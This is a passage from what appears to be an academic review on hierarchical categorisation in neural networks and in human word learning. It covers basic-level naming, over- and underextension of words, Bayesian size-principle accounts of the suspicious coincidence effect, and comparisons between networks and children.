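Pictures can therefore supply a hierarchy, and labels affect how much of its detail reaches the output. Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021), in *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*, come closer to testing whether any level of that hierarchy stands out. They trained small networks on 30 categories, such as lion, banana and minivan, which belonged to ten superordinates, such as mammal, fruit and vehicle. One network learned only the 30 narrower labels, another learned only the ten broad ones, and two learned both in different orders.

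The researchers then froze each network and trained a probe on its embeddings to identify the 30 categories in new pictures. They also scored how well separated the categories were by comparing the distance between categories with the spread within them, where a higher score means better separation.

| Training labels | Accuracy on the 30 basic categories | Separation, superordinate | Separation, basic |
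|---|---|---|---|
| Basic only | 87% | 1.10 | 1.73 |
| Superordinate only | 80% | 1.23 | 1.64 |
| Basic, then superordinate | 85% | 1.29 | 1.82 |
| Superordinate, then basic | 86% | 1.20 | 1.79 |

The second row is the most informative because that network's training didn't require it to separate lions from gazelles, which were both labelled "mammal". A probe could still identify the 30 basic categories from its embeddings with 80% accuracy, compared with about 3% for guessing. In all four networks, the basic categories were better separated than the superordinates, and the training labels did not significantly affect separation at either level. Lions therefore form a tighter group than mammals whether or not the network is trained with a label for lions.

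This looks like a basic-level advantage that comes from the images, but without subordinate categories, we can't tell whether scores peak at the basic level or keep rising as categories get narrower. Particular breeds of dog might have scored higher, because members of a narrower group are usually more alike, or lower, because different breeds also resemble one another. Each superordinate also had only three categories, and lions, gazelles and orangutans are easy to tell apart. Lions, tigers and leopards would be a harder test.

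### Does it help to learn one level first?

Training on one level of labels before another can improve a network, and some researchers have taken this as a sign that the level trained first is special. *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition* reports the best-known example. Paid online workers sorted ImageNet's 1,860 categories, including the broader ones above the usual 1,000 labels, into subordinate, basic and superordinate levels. The researchers settled disagreements by hand, which left 308 basic-level categories. They trained AlexNet on these first and then on the usual 1,000 labels. For comparison, they trained other networks for just as long without basic-level labels. They scored each network by how often the correct label was among its five best guesses.

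| First stage | Second stage | Correct label in best five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 labels | 80.13% |
| 1,000 labels | 1,000 labels | 81.16% |
| 305 random categories | 1,000 labels | 81.17% |
| 308 basic-level categories | 1,000 labels | 81.48% |
| 308 basic-level categories, with output weights copied | 1,000 labels | 82.14% |

The total gain from the first row to the last is two percentage points. Half of it comes from longer training, since a first stage on the same 1,000 labels adds 1.03 points. Basic-level labels add another 0.32. The remaining 0.66 comes from copying output weights, so that all 118 dog breeds began the second stage with the weights the network had learned for "dog". Copying the weights provides information about which labels belong together, which could help at other levels too. The paper calls the gains small, and without a measure of how much scores vary between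 training runs, a difference of 0.32 could be noise.

Ahn and colleagues found that a network trained on superordinate labels before basic ones performed best overall on noisy and blurred pictures. It also relied more on shape. They tested this with pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. Of the network's basic-level answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 59% matched the shape, compared with less than half for the networks trained on a single level.

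In another test, 51 people saw three objects at a time and picked the odd one out. When two of the three shared a superordinate (a lemon and an orange shown with a minivan, for example), the networks with superordinate labels predicted people's choices about 90% of the time. The basic-only network was right 87% of the time, and always choosing the most popular human answer would have given 92%. The superordinate-first network also had a higher average correlation with brain scans than the basic-only network, at 0.54 against 0.50, but the difference was not significant and the scans came from only three people.

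As a control, Ahn and colleagues grouped the 30 categories at random, so that one false superordinate might contain flutes, lemons and lions. Networks trained first on these meaningless groups sometimes did about as well on robustness and similarity to brain responses as those trained first on real ones. The researchers conclude that coarse labels help in general and that earlier work was wrong to credit something particular to the basic level. Their evidence supports this for robustness. It also weakens the case that the superordinate level is special, because most of the benefit apparently didn't require a real taxonomy.

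The two papers also assign some categories to different levels. The first includes "bird" and "kitchen appliance" among its 308 basic-level categories, while Ahn and colleagues count both as superordinate. The students in 1976 treated "bird" as basic. If "bird" is basic, part of the superordinate-first training was actually basic-first training, and comparing the two levels means little until researchers establish the levels by testing people.

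### Learning from blurred pictures

Members of a basic-level category tend to share an outline. Blurring a picture keeps the outline and removes detail, so it might make these categories easier to learn. In *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023) asked whether young infants' poor vision could help them acquire basic-level categories. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with many more layers than AlexNet, on Ecoset. In some conditions, the pictures started very blurred and sharpened over the first 50 passes through the data. They repeated each condition ten times with different starting weights.

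Early blur improved the accuracy of networks trained on grey pictures, and the improvement lasted after the pictures became sharp. It made almost no difference to networks trained on colour pictures, which were more accurate overall. Jinsi and colleagues point out that young infants also see colour poorly, which makes the grey condition more realistic. But the benefit became less apparent when they adjusted the size of the training steps in the usual way, so early blur may partly make up for an inefficient training procedure. They also describe a study by Avberšek and colleagues, which found that the benefits of early blur lasted only if some blurred pictures remained in the training data.

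In the second stage of the experiment, the researchers continued training the networks on ImageNet and scored its basic and subordinate labels separately. Among the grey networks, those whose blur had faded at a steady rate did better on both kinds of label. If blur helped by drawing out the shapes that members of a basic-level category share, it should have helped less with breeds of dog, which often differ in detail. The result fits a more general benefit from starting with simpler pictures. Because the first stage used only basic-level labels, the experiment can't show that blur makes a network favour that level over another.

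### Copied from text or found in images

The label experiments concern what a network can tell apart. To see how a vision-language model chooses a name, it helps to write down what an ideal one would do. Suppose it has learned exactly how often people use each name for each kind of thing. The probability that it gives a particular name to a picture is then

P(name | picture) = Σ P(kind | picture) × P(name | kind)

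where the sum runs over the kinds of thing the picture might show. The first factor depends on the picture and on how well the model can distinguish similar things. The second depends on the text that people wrote.

A model might consider a picture 60% likely to show a Dalmatian, 30% likely to show another breed of dog and 10% likely to show a cat. If people used "animal", the basic-level name and the breed name equally often for every kind, the probabilities would be 0.33 for "animal", 0.30 for "dog" and 0.20 for "Dalmatian". The broadest name is the most probable because it is right whichever kind the picture shows. Cue validity never favours "dog" over "animal" for the same reason. If people instead use the basic-level name 80% of the time, the breed name 15% and "animal" 5%, the probability of "dog" rises to 0.72, while "Dalmatian" falls to 0.09 and "animal" to 0.05.

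In this ideal case, similarity between images only lowers the model's confidence in narrow names, which favours broad ones. It can't create a preference for the middle level, so the preference for "dog" has to come from the text. In real models, similarity can also affect which names they learn fastest, but in Rogers and McClelland's simulations it gave the basic level only a slight advantage. I therefore think copying the text better explains a preference as strong as people's. Later training may add to this preference. Sawyer and colleagues suggest that models tuned on human ratings could come to favour basic-level names because the raters do.

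The formula also shows how an expert prompt could work. Breeders presumably write "Dalmatian" much more often than other people do. If the prompt leads the model to imitate breeders' text, using breed names 70% of the time, "dog" 28% and "animal" 2%, then "Dalmatian" gets 0.42 and "dog" 0.25. The prompt does not make the model better at recognising Dalmatians. This differs from Rogers and McClelland's account of human experts, in which experience with birds makes it easier to tell birds apart.

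A model that recognises breeds poorly should change its naming less. If it assigns a probability of only 30% to Dalmatian and 60% to other breeds, "dog" stays ahead of "Dalmatian" by 0.25 to 0.21, even with a breeder's choice of words. This may be one reason why Leong and Lake's prompts did not change LLaVA's naming, although LLaVA may also have followed instructions less well. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking the model to choose between breed names with and without the expert prompt. If accuracy stays the same while free naming changes, the prompt has affected only the choice of words.

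In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) conclude that how taxonomic knowledge carries over between language and images depends on an interaction between the structure of language and the information in the input. A model may learn from text that Dalmatians are dogs, but it still needs to recognise something in the picture before it can use that fact.

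A direct test would train two vision-language models on the same pictures and change only the captions. One set of captions would keep the names people chose, and the other would use superordinate, basic and subordinate names equally often, ideally with invented words so that earlier training on text could not favour any level. If the second model still used basic names most often for new pictures, copying could not be the whole explanation. If the formula is roughly right, the second model should show no clear preference on easy pictures and use the broadest name on hard ones.

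## Overextension and underextension of a category

The level at which a model prefers to name things does not determine the boundaries of its categories. A model that usually says "dog" for dogs may also say it for foxes, or fail to say it for chihuahuas. To study these boundaries, researchers compare the set of things to which the model applies a word with a reference set, usually the things to which adults agree the word applies. Overextension means applying the word to things outside the reference set, and underextension means failing to apply it to some things in the set.

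### How the threshold changes both errors

The overextension rate is the share of non-members that a model accepts into a category, and the underextension rate is the share of members that it rejects. A model can make both errors at once, for example by accepting foxes as dogs and rejecting chihuahuas, so researchers need to report both rates.

Many models give each picture a score and accept it as a dog if the score is above a threshold. With a lower threshold, a model accepts more pictures of dogs and more pictures of other things. Suppose two models each judge 20 dogs and 20 other animals.

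| Model | Dogs accepted | Other animals accepted | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 18 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 75% | 1.5 |
| Strict | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 75% | 1.5 |

The last column comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how willing they are to say yes. It measures discriminability as

d′ = z(share of dogs accepted) − z(share of other animals accepted)

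where z turns a proportion into a position on a normal curve: 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 40% becomes −0.25. For the lenient model, d′ is 1.28 + 0.25, or about 1.5. For the strict model it is 0.25 + 1.28, which is the same. The models separate dogs from other animals equally well, yet the lenient one mainly overextends "dog" and the strict one mainly underextends it.

The lenient and strict results could even come from the same network. If its scores average 0 for other animals and 1.53 for dogs, each with a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 0.25 produces the lenient results and a threshold of 1.28 produces the strict ones. At 0.77, halfway between the averages, the network would miss 22% of the dogs and accept 22% of the other animals as dogs. A high overextension rate is therefore weak evidence that a network represents dogs too broadly, unless the rate stays high at other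 reasonable thresholds.

Counting accepted items can also mislead. Given 20 dogs and 200 similar outsiders, the strict model would accept 12 dogs and about 20 outsiders. Most of the items it accepted as dogs would then not be dogs, although its acceptance rates for dogs and outsiders had not changed.

### Other causes of the same mistakes

Random error can cause a model to both reject members of a category and accept non-members, even if the category's boundary is correct. A model that guesses yes or no at random on a fifth of trials, and is otherwise accurate, will miss about 10% of dogs and accept about 10% of everything else, including both wolves and trucks. A model that overextends "dog" should accept wolves much more often than trucks. In people, random errors also change when the experimenter repeats the test. But an ordinary network gives the same answer to the same picture every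 time, so researchers have to vary the picture slightly or retrain the network to see whether its errors change.

A child may also call a squirrel "dog" because they lack the right word, even if they know it isn't a dog. Similarly, an image classifier with no label for squirrels has to choose one of the labels it has. Asking "Is this a dog?" removes the need to find another name. So does asking a child to point to the dog when a dog and a squirrel are both present.

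Overfitting means that a network does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. If it memorises the dogs in its training set, it may reject new dogs, which looks like underextension. Comparing old and new pictures helps to tell them apart, since a strict threshold will usually exclude some of the training dogs too, while memorisation will not. (Underextension can also occur inside a network, through what researchers call absorption, when a feature for a broad category fails to fire on some of its members.)

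### What children overextend

*A computational theory of child overextension* (Ferreira Pinto and Xu, 2020) brings together much of the evidence on children. Citing Eve Clark's 1973 work, it places overextension mostly between the ages of one and two and a half. It also collects 236 reported pairs of a word and a thing that a child wrongly used it for, such as "ball" for a balloon. The list shows which errors children make but not how common they are, because calculating a rate would also require a count of correct uses.

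Leslie Rescorla's 1980 diary study of six children describes the similarities behind these errors. Some errors linked things of a similar kind, such as "dog" for a squirrel. Others linked things that look alike, such as "ball" for an apple, or things that often occur together, such as "key" for a door. A door is far from a key in a taxonomy and doesn't look like one, so a test that offered a child only keys and similar tools would miss this error.

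An older example from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky is even harder to describe as an overly wide boundary. A child said "quah" for a duck on a pond, then for water and other liquids, including milk. The child also used it for a coin with an eagle on it, and later for other round objects. Each of these things resembles another, but no threshold on similarity to ducks would include coins and milk while excluding most other animals.

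Children often understand a word but use another in its place. One child in Rescorla's study always picked out the strawberry on hearing "strawberry", but called strawberries "apple". Ferreira Pinto and Xu describe three explanations for overextension. The child may not yet distinguish the two concepts, may lack the right word and use a near one, or may know the right word but fail to retrieve it in time. The strawberry case counts against the first explanation, at least for that child, and because the child understood the word, failed retrieval looks like the best of the three. Other children do overextend words in comprehension, and researchers disagree about how closely those errors match the errors in speech.

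### One similarity space for speaking and understanding

Ferreira Pinto and Xu propose that the same knowledge produces both patterns. When a child wants to name a thing c, their model gives each known word w the probability

P(w | c) = sim(c, w) × P(w) / (the sum of the same product over all known words)

where sim(c, w) is the similarity between the thing and what the word normally refers to, and P(w) is the word's relative frequency in the speech that children hear. When the child hears w, the model instead chooses among the things present:

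P(c | w) = sim(c, w) / (the sum of similarities over all things present)

Word frequency appears only in the first formula, because Ferreira Pinto and Xu assume that retrieving a word takes more effort than recognising it.

Suppose a strawberry has a similarity of 1 to the usual meaning of "strawberry" and 0.3 to that of "apple", and the child hears "apple" nine times as often. When the child names the strawberry, "apple" scores 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and "strawberry" scores 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, so the child says "apple" 73% of the time. With the same knowledge of strawberries, a child who hears "strawberry" with one apple and one strawberry on the table chooses the strawberry with probability 1 / 1.3, or 77%.

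The difference can arise even when all the words are equally common. If the child knows ten other fruit words, each with a similarity of 0.3 to a strawberry, the probability of saying "strawberry" is only 1 / 4. Speaking requires a choice among every known word, while a comprehension test usually offers a few objects. D'Souza, D'Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Comprehension–Production Vocabulary Gap Through Neural Networks and Cross‐Syndrome Evidence*, make the same point about vocabulary in general. They also built a network that links words with objects, in which comprehension develops before production. But they chose its settings to produce this order, so the result illustrates their explanation more than it tests it.

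To measure similarity, Ferreira Pinto and Xu combine three sources that correspond to Rescorla's three links. The distance between two things in WordNet is

1 − 2N / (N₁ + N₂)

where N₁ and N₂ are the depths of the two things in the hierarchy and N is the depth of the narrowest category that contains both. Visual similarity comes from the embeddings of VGG-19, averaged over as many as 256 pictures of each thing. For things that occur together, such as keys and doors, they use data on which words people associate with one another.

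The model accounts for the words children were reported to use across these different kinds of link, and for the gap between speech and comprehension in laboratory experiments. It therefore addresses the pattern of children's errors, which a model that only matched their error rate would not. But WordNet and word associations reflect what adults know. A one-year-old may not connect keys with doors as strongly as an adult does, so the model's success doesn't show that children have the same similarity space.

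### Both errors in one learner

In 1992, Kim Plunkett and colleagues described a network that made both overextension and underextension errors. D'Souza and colleagues cite it among earlier models of word learning. Children make both errors too, but this is a loose match, because any learner makes both at almost any threshold when the scores of members and non-members overlap. A closer match would require the network to make each error on the same things as children, or at a similar stage of learning.

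*Logical word learning*, a study of kinship terms, makes more specific predictions about stages. Its model, which is not a neural network, learns rules from examples. Early underextension comes from the particular people in the first examples, and later overextension comes from rules that are too general. After five examples of "uncle", the model applies the word to everyone in the parents' generation. By 14 examples it applies the word only to the men of that generation, and at around 33 it uses the word much as an adult would. It needs about 45 examples to learn a rule that also works in other families.

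Saxe and colleagues' linear network also makes overextension errors that disappear with training. For example, it briefly predicts that a salmon can fly. This error comes from similarity between internal patterns, whereas the kinship model's error comes from a rule that covers too many people.

### Early answers that ignore the item

A learner can also overextend a label without confusing similar things. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, studied a stage in which learners respond by base rates, or how often each answer is correct overall. A learner that ignores the item does best by always giving the average of all the correct answers. In the eight-kind taxonomy of animals and vehicles, it would give 0.5 for "animal", 0.25 for "dog" and 0.125 for "Dalmatian", even when the item is a boat.

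The researchers taught ten people which plants grew on eight invented planets, in three daily sessions of about an hour each. Each planet had three plants, one from each level of a hidden hierarchy, so some plants grew on several planets. On each trial, people saw a planet, pressed three buttons and received feedback. The researchers also trained linear networks and convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, on the same hierarchy.

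The researchers measured how often a learner correctly left out a label that did not apply. Guessing gives the same score at every category level. Early in training, the score for the broadest labels fell in people and both types of network, which means they gave these labels to too many items. A second group of 46 people, recruited online, learned more slowly but showed the same pattern.

A linear network does this only if it has bias terms, which are adjustable numbers that act like the weights from an extra input that is always on. In the eight-kind taxonomy, adding this input triples the singular value of the mode that treats all kinds alike, from 3.61 to 10.8, and leaves the contrast between animals and vehicles at 3.61. If both modes start at a strength of 0.01, the network has half learned the average answer at t = 0.22, but half learns the contrast between animals and vehicles only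 at t = 0.82. At t = 0.4, its output for a feature common to all animals is about 0.51 for a dog and 0.47 for a boat.

Images can have the same effect without bias terms, because pictures in different classes have much in common. When Rubruck and colleagues placed each class of handwritten digit in its own part of a larger image, so that the classes no longer overlapped, convolutional networks without bias terms stopped giving the average answer first. The experiment with people can't show which of these causes, if either, produced the participants' early errors.

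The networks match people in which labels they overuse and roughly when, but not in how fast they learn. The task format also limits what the errors show. People had to press three buttons for each planet, and each planet had exactly three correct labels, so anyone who overextended one label also underextended another by leaving a correct button unpressed.

These early errors also differ from those in Rescorla's diaries. A learner that responds by base rates would label a cup "dog" as readily as a squirrel. Testing both items that resemble dogs and items that don't would show whether a network's early overextension resembles children's, which a total count of errors would not show.

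### Children and a network on the same invented categories

In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) compared 24 children aged five to seven with a convolutional network. Both learned invented categories, such as "modi", that depended on an object's size, shape or surface pattern. They saw six pairs of objects, with labels for one, three or all six pairs. Some sets of pairs made the relevant feature easy to isolate, while others varied in distracting ways.

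The table averages the published results over these conditions.

| Feature that defines the category | Children | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 71% | 95% |
| Shape | 93% | 63% |
| Pattern | 88% | 85% |
| All three | 84% | 81% |

The overall scores were almost the same, but children had most difficulty with size and the network with shape. When all six pairs were labelled, distracting pairs lowered children's score for size categories from 100% to 48% but raised the network's from 90% to 100%.

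The scores don't show whether either learner overextended the categories. In the test, children picked out the modis from six members and six outsiders, but their score is the percentage of members they picked, so a child who picked all 12 objects would score 100%. The network's score is its accuracy on members and outsiders together, so a network that accepted everything would score 50% on an equal mixture. The children scored 48% on size, so they missed about half the members, but without the number of outsiders they picked, it is unclear whether they underextended the category or guessed.

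The two sets of percentages therefore measure different things, so the 84% and 81% are less comparable than they look. The network may also have had an advantage in training, because for unlabelled pairs it received a signal indicating whether the two objects belonged to the same category, whereas children heard only "Look at these!" The contrast between size and shape is too large for this to be the whole explanation, and it fits earlier evidence that convolutional networks rely heavily on texture.

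### Learning one word for two categories

A child who says "doggie" for both cats and dogs is using one word for two adult categories. In *Lexical Consensus*, Vera (2026) asked how well artificial learners acquire such words when they are deliberately taught them. Vera calls the words "coherent overextensions" when the two categories look alike, although using the word for both categories is the correct answer in this study.

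The learners received embeddings from DINOv2, an image encoder whose weights stayed fixed. They saw five pictures for each of three invented words, then chose one of the three words for each new picture. The main learner averaged the embeddings for each word and chose the word whose average was closest to the new picture's embedding. A related paper, *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (Vera, 2026), gives the average distances between the joined categories.

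| Word | Distance between its categories | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One category | – | 94.3% |
| Two near categories | 0.36 | 84.7% |
| Two categories at a middle distance | 0.56 | 65.4% |
| Two far categories | 0.69 | 53.0% |

For example, one near word meant "cat or dog" and one far word meant "frog or truck". Accuracy on the far words was above the 33% expected from guessing, so the learners had learned something about them, although *Lexical Consensus* describes this accuracy as approaching chance. The average of frogs and trucks lies between the two groups and is close to neither, which explains part of the decline. But accuracy declined just as much for learners that stored individual examples, so averaging can't be the only cause.

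The competing words may be another cause. A learner never has to separate cats from dogs if one word covers both. But if one word covers frogs and trucks and another includes cars, the learner must separate trucks from cars while treating trucks and frogs alike. A second experiment in *Lexical Consensus* reduces this problem by testing 100 two-category words against words for single, unrelated categories. Accuracy was about 88% for near pairs and 82% for far pairs.

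In that experiment, accuracy fell by 0.212 for each unit of distance. At this rate, the increase in distance from the near to the far words in the table would lower accuracy by only about 7 points, while the actual drop was 32. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different sets of pictures. Only one of the three words in the second experiment joined two categories, so the effect on that word could be up to three times as large, or about 21 points. Even then, a third of the drop would remain, which the competing words could plausibly explain. The table also includes only three or four category pairs at each distance.

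The second experiment separated visual distance from distance in WordNet, and only visual distance predicted accuracy. As the later paper acknowledges, this follows almost directly from the design, because the learners had access only to visual embeddings. They could make something like the "ball" error but had no information that would lead them to call a door "key". Their accuracy by distance loosely agrees with the fact that children use one word for cats and dogs more readily than for frogs and trucks, but it does not show that the learners make the same errors as children.

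The forced choice among three words also makes it impossible to separate overextension from underextension, because every mistake involves both. If the learner gives a frog the word for ships, it has overextended the word for ships and underextended the word for frogs. *Lexical Consensus* measured the two errors separately only in a test where the learner could reject a picture as unfamiliar. At the threshold the paper reports as optimal, the learner rejected all of the non-members and 30% of the members. By these rates the learner underextends its words, but at a lower threshold it would have accepted more members and perhaps some non-members.

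### The same acceptance rate with different boundaries

Vera's later paper compares encoders with adults on the same pictures, using data from experiments by the psychologists Lewis and Frank. After seeing three varied examples of a new word for animals, vegetables or vehicles, adults accepted 77.5% of other pictures from that category and 0.3% of pictures from the other two. The encoder-based learners accepted a picture if it was at least as typical of the examples as the least typical example.

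The learner accepted 10 of 12 members of the taught category with each of two encoders, but it overextended the words with only one of them. With DINOv2-base, a larger version of the encoder in *Lexical Consensus*, it also accepted 20 of 48 outsiders. With a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, it accepted no outsiders. A study that tested only members would have missed this difference. The rule for accepting pictures may explain part of the difference, since it sets a different threshold for each encoder.

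Both learners differed from people on a photograph of a turtle. Adults accepted it as an example of the animal word in 431 of 600 sessions and of the vehicle word in only one. The DINOv2-base learner accepted it for both words, and the vision-transformer learner rejected it for both.

The pattern of rejections gives the vision transformer slightly more support. The two members it rejected, the turtle and a red railway car, were among the three that adults accepted least often. Two members chosen at random would both be among those three about one time in 22. But the vision transformer had the most favourable result of eight trained encoders, and Vera designed the comparison after seeing the adults' answers, so the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

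## How far a new word is extended from a few examples

A single example of a new word gives little evidence of how widely the word applies. If a speaker points to a Dalmatian and says "fep", the word could mean Dalmatian, dog or animal. Psychologists teach people invented words like this to study how widely they extend a word and how that changes with more examples. People often extend a word less widely after three examples of one subordinate kind, such as three Dalmatians, than after one. This narrowing is called the suspicious coincidence effect.

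### Three Dalmatians instead of one

Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, taught adults and four-year-olds invented words for animals, vehicles and vegetables. For an animal word, learners might see one Dalmatian, three Dalmatians, three dogs of different breeds, or three different animals. The learners then picked everything else the word applied to from a larger set. After one Dalmatian, people tended to choose other Dalmatians and, less often, other dogs, but not other animals. Both adults and children chose other dogs less often after three Dalmatians than after one.

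The two extra Dalmatians don't rule out any likely meaning. "Dog" and "animal" fit all three examples as well as they fit the first, so a learner who only eliminates impossible meanings should respond to three Dalmatians as they do to one. Tracking which features go with the word doesn't distinguish "dog" from "Dalmatian" either, because every fep so far has had all the features of both. Xu and Tenenbaum argue that people are sensitive to coincidence. If "fep" meant "dog", it would be strange for three feps chosen at random all to be Dalmatians.

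### The size principle

Their account turns this intuition into a calculation with Bayes' rule, which combines how plausible a meaning was beforehand with how well it predicts the examples. (Tenenbaum and Xu (2000), in *Word learning as Bayesian inference*, had presented an earlier version.) For a possible meaning h and a set of examples X,

p(h | X) = p(h) × p(X | h) / (the sum of the same product over all possible meanings)

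Here p(h) is the prior, the probability of the meaning before any examples, and p(X | h) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing these examples if the meaning is h. To find the likelihood, suppose that the speaker picks each example at random from the things the word covers. If the word covers five things, each has a one in five chance of being the first example. The picks are independent, so their probabilities multiply. For n examples,

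p(X | h) = (1 / size of h)ⁿ

as long as h covers all of them. If it doesn't, the likelihood is zero. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle. A smaller category gives a higher probability to the same examples, and its advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

The learner may still be unsure what "fep" means when deciding whether a poodle is a fep. The probability that the poodle is a fep is the total probability of all the meanings that cover both the poodle and the examples.

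Suppose there are 500 animals, of which 50 are dogs, including 5 Dalmatians, and that the learner prefers the basic level, giving "Dalmatian" a prior of 0.2, "dog" 0.6 and "animal" 0.2. After one Dalmatian, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.2/5 = 0.04, 0.6/50 = 0.012 and 0.2/500 = 0.0004. Only "dog" and "animal" cover dogs of other breeds, so the chance of extending the word to one of them is 0.0124/0.0524, or about 0.24. After three Dalmatians, the sizes are cubed and the chance falls to about 0.003.

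| Examples | Chance of extending to other dogs | Chance of extending to other animals |
|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian | 0.24 | 0.008 |
| Two Dalmatians | 0.03 | 0.0001 |
| Three Dalmatians | 0.003 | 0.000001 |
| Three dogs of different breeds | 1 | 0.0003 |
| Three different animals | 1 | 1 |

The results in the last two rows come mostly from ruling out meanings. If a poodle is called "fep", the word can't mean "Dalmatian", and if a horse is called "fep", it can't mean "dog" either. Only the first three rows need the size principle to explain why the chance changes.

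The principle also depends on the speaker choosing examples because the word applies to them. If someone picked objects without regard to the word and then said whether each was a fep, every meaning that covered the examples would predict the answers equally well. The chance that the word applies to other dogs would stay at 0.8 however many Dalmatians the learner saw. As this argument predicts, Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, cite earlier experiments in which people narrowed a word's meaning only when an informative teacher had chosen the examples.

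### Where the basic level enters

The calculation does not by itself produce a preference for the basic level. The learner in the example starts by considering "dog" three times as probable as "Dalmatian", but a single Dalmatian makes "Dalmatian" more than three times as probable as "dog". For the two to be equally probable after one example, the prior for "dog" would have to be ten times the prior for "Dalmatian". The learner is also more likely to extend the word to other dogs if the categories are closer in size. With sizes of 5, 10 and 20 and the original priors, the chance of doing so is 0.64 after one Dalmatian and 0.28 after three.

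The size principle explains how further examples change the range of things a word is applied to, but the initial range depends on the priors and the sizes of the candidate categories. Xu and Tenenbaum note that researchers disagree about whether children prefer basic-level meanings for new words. Their framework can include such a preference in the prior, but it doesn't explain where the preference comes from.

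The model's predictions also depend on which meanings are allowed. If every set of objects were equally likely in advance to be the meaning of "fep", a poodle and a teapot would have the same chance of being feps however many Dalmatians were given as examples, because nothing in the calculation would distinguish them. Xu and Tenenbaum therefore allow only the groups in a taxonomy, which they build from people's ratings of how similar the objects are. This gives the model much of the structure that a neural network would have to learn from pictures or text.

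### One example first, or three

In 2011, Spencer and colleagues reported that the effect depends on whether people see the examples together or one after another. When three Dalmatians appeared together, people extended the word less widely than after seeing a single Dalmatian, as in the earlier experiments. But when the three appeared one after another, people extended it to other dogs more often than after seeing a single Dalmatian. They explained the effect through memory and attention instead of sampling. In their account, seeing objects side by side makes their shared details easier to compare and remember, which leads to a narrower category.

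Lewis and Frank noticed other differences between the 2011 experiments and the original ones. They ran 12 experiments online with 50 participants each, varying four parts of the design. In each trial, participants saw one or three examples of a new word, such as "wug", and clicked on all the other wugs in a grid of 24 pictures. Eight of the pictures came from the same broad category as the examples: two subordinate matches, two basic-level matches and four superordinate matches. Lewis and Frank compared how often participants chose the two basic-level matches after one subordinate example and after three.

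They measured this difference with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. A positive value means people narrowed the word's meaning after three examples. The table shows the published results averaged over the three experiments of each type.

| Order of trials | Examples shown together | Examples shown in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| One-example trials first | 1.19 | 1.31 |
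| Three-example trials first | −0.01 | −0.30 |

The order of the trials made a large difference, but showing the examples in sequence did not by itself remove the effect. Whether trials of the same type came in blocks and whether the same word appeared in both types of trial had no reliable influence. Lewis and Frank reproduced the reversal when they copied the 2011 method exactly, but it was small (d = −0.43), and in the other two experiments with the same order and timing the result was not clearly different from zero.

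When the three-example trials came first, people chose narrowly even in the later one-example trials. Lewis and Frank suggest that participants remembered the earlier examples and so did not treat a single pepper, for example, as the only evidence about the word. That explanation fits best when the word stays the same, because if "wug" named three green peppers and "dax" then names one, the earlier peppers are not examples of a dax. Yet the difference between one and three examples disappeared whether or not the word changed. Participants may instead have learned from the first trials that the task was about narrow kinds, or they may have tried to answer consistently.

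Conversely, the one-example trials might create the effect when they come first, because participants notice the change to three examples and look for a reason. One of Xu and Tenenbaum's original experiments counts against this, because it still found an effect (d = 1.01) when some participants saw one example and others saw three.

Sequential trials also provide some evidence about what people count as an example. In the one-example version, the same picture appeared three times. If people had treated each appearance as a new random pick, the size principle would predict the same result as for three separate Dalmatians. The results differed greatly when these trials came first, which suggests that people count distinct objects rather than appearances.

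### A model of the reversal

*The Interaction of Memory and Attention in Novel Word Generalization* (Grant, Nematzadeh and Stevenson, 2016) modelled the reversal computationally before the 12 experiments. The model records how strongly a new word is associated with features at each level, such as "Dalmatian", "dog" and "animal". Repeated pairings count for less, so the second Dalmatian in a sequence adds half as much as the first, and the third adds a third as much as the first. The associations also weaken over time, faster for narrow features than for broad ones.

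One Dalmatian adds 1 to the link between "fep" and "Dalmatian", and three shown together add 3. Three shown in sequence add 1, 0.5 and 0.33, or 1.83 in total, which is still more than one Dalmatian adds. But with a decay rate of 1 for this feature, forgetting reduces the total to about 0.79 by the time the third Dalmatian appears, so the word is less closely tied to Dalmatians than after one example and extends more easily to other breeds.

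The model shows that memory and attention could produce a reversal, but if Lewis and Frank are right, it explains the wrong pattern. Each simulation starts with no earlier trials, and the model predicts a reversal whenever examples appear in sequence. But people who began with one-example trials showed a strong suspicious coincidence effect when examples appeared in sequence. To fit both results, the model would need to carry something over from one trial to the next.

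Its treatment of the basic level has the same limitation as the Bayesian account's. Grant and colleagues report that an earlier version matched children's answers without a built-in preference for that level. But it matched adults' answers only when the researchers set it in advance to generalise more readily to a new breed of dog than to a new kind of animal.

### Four ways of labelling the same pictures

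Image classifiers could learn the structure that Xu and Tenenbaum took from people's similarity ratings. Peterson and colleagues tested this in *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels*, with four versions of the classifier Inception V3. The subordinate labels were ImageNet's usual 1,000, and the 308 basic-level labels came from the earlier study of basic-level training. The first network trained only on subordinate labels and the second only on basic-level labels. The other two were eventually trained on both sets, but the third started with only basic-level labels and the fourth with only subordinate ones.

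The researchers showed each network one example of a subordinate kind, three examples of that kind, or three examples of different kinds within a basic-level category. They averaged the embeddings of the examples and measured the distance d from this average to the embedding of each test picture. The strength of generalisation to a picture was

g = e^(−n × d) / (the sum of e^(−n × d) over all test pictures)

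where n is the number of examples. They then divided all the scores by the highest one. Suppose that a test poodle is 0.5 units farther from the examples than the closest test Dalmatian. The poodle's score is e^(−0.5), or 0.61, after one example. If the distances stay the same, it falls to e^(−1.5), or 0.22, after three.

| Training labels | Basic-level bias | Variance explained in human similarity ratings |
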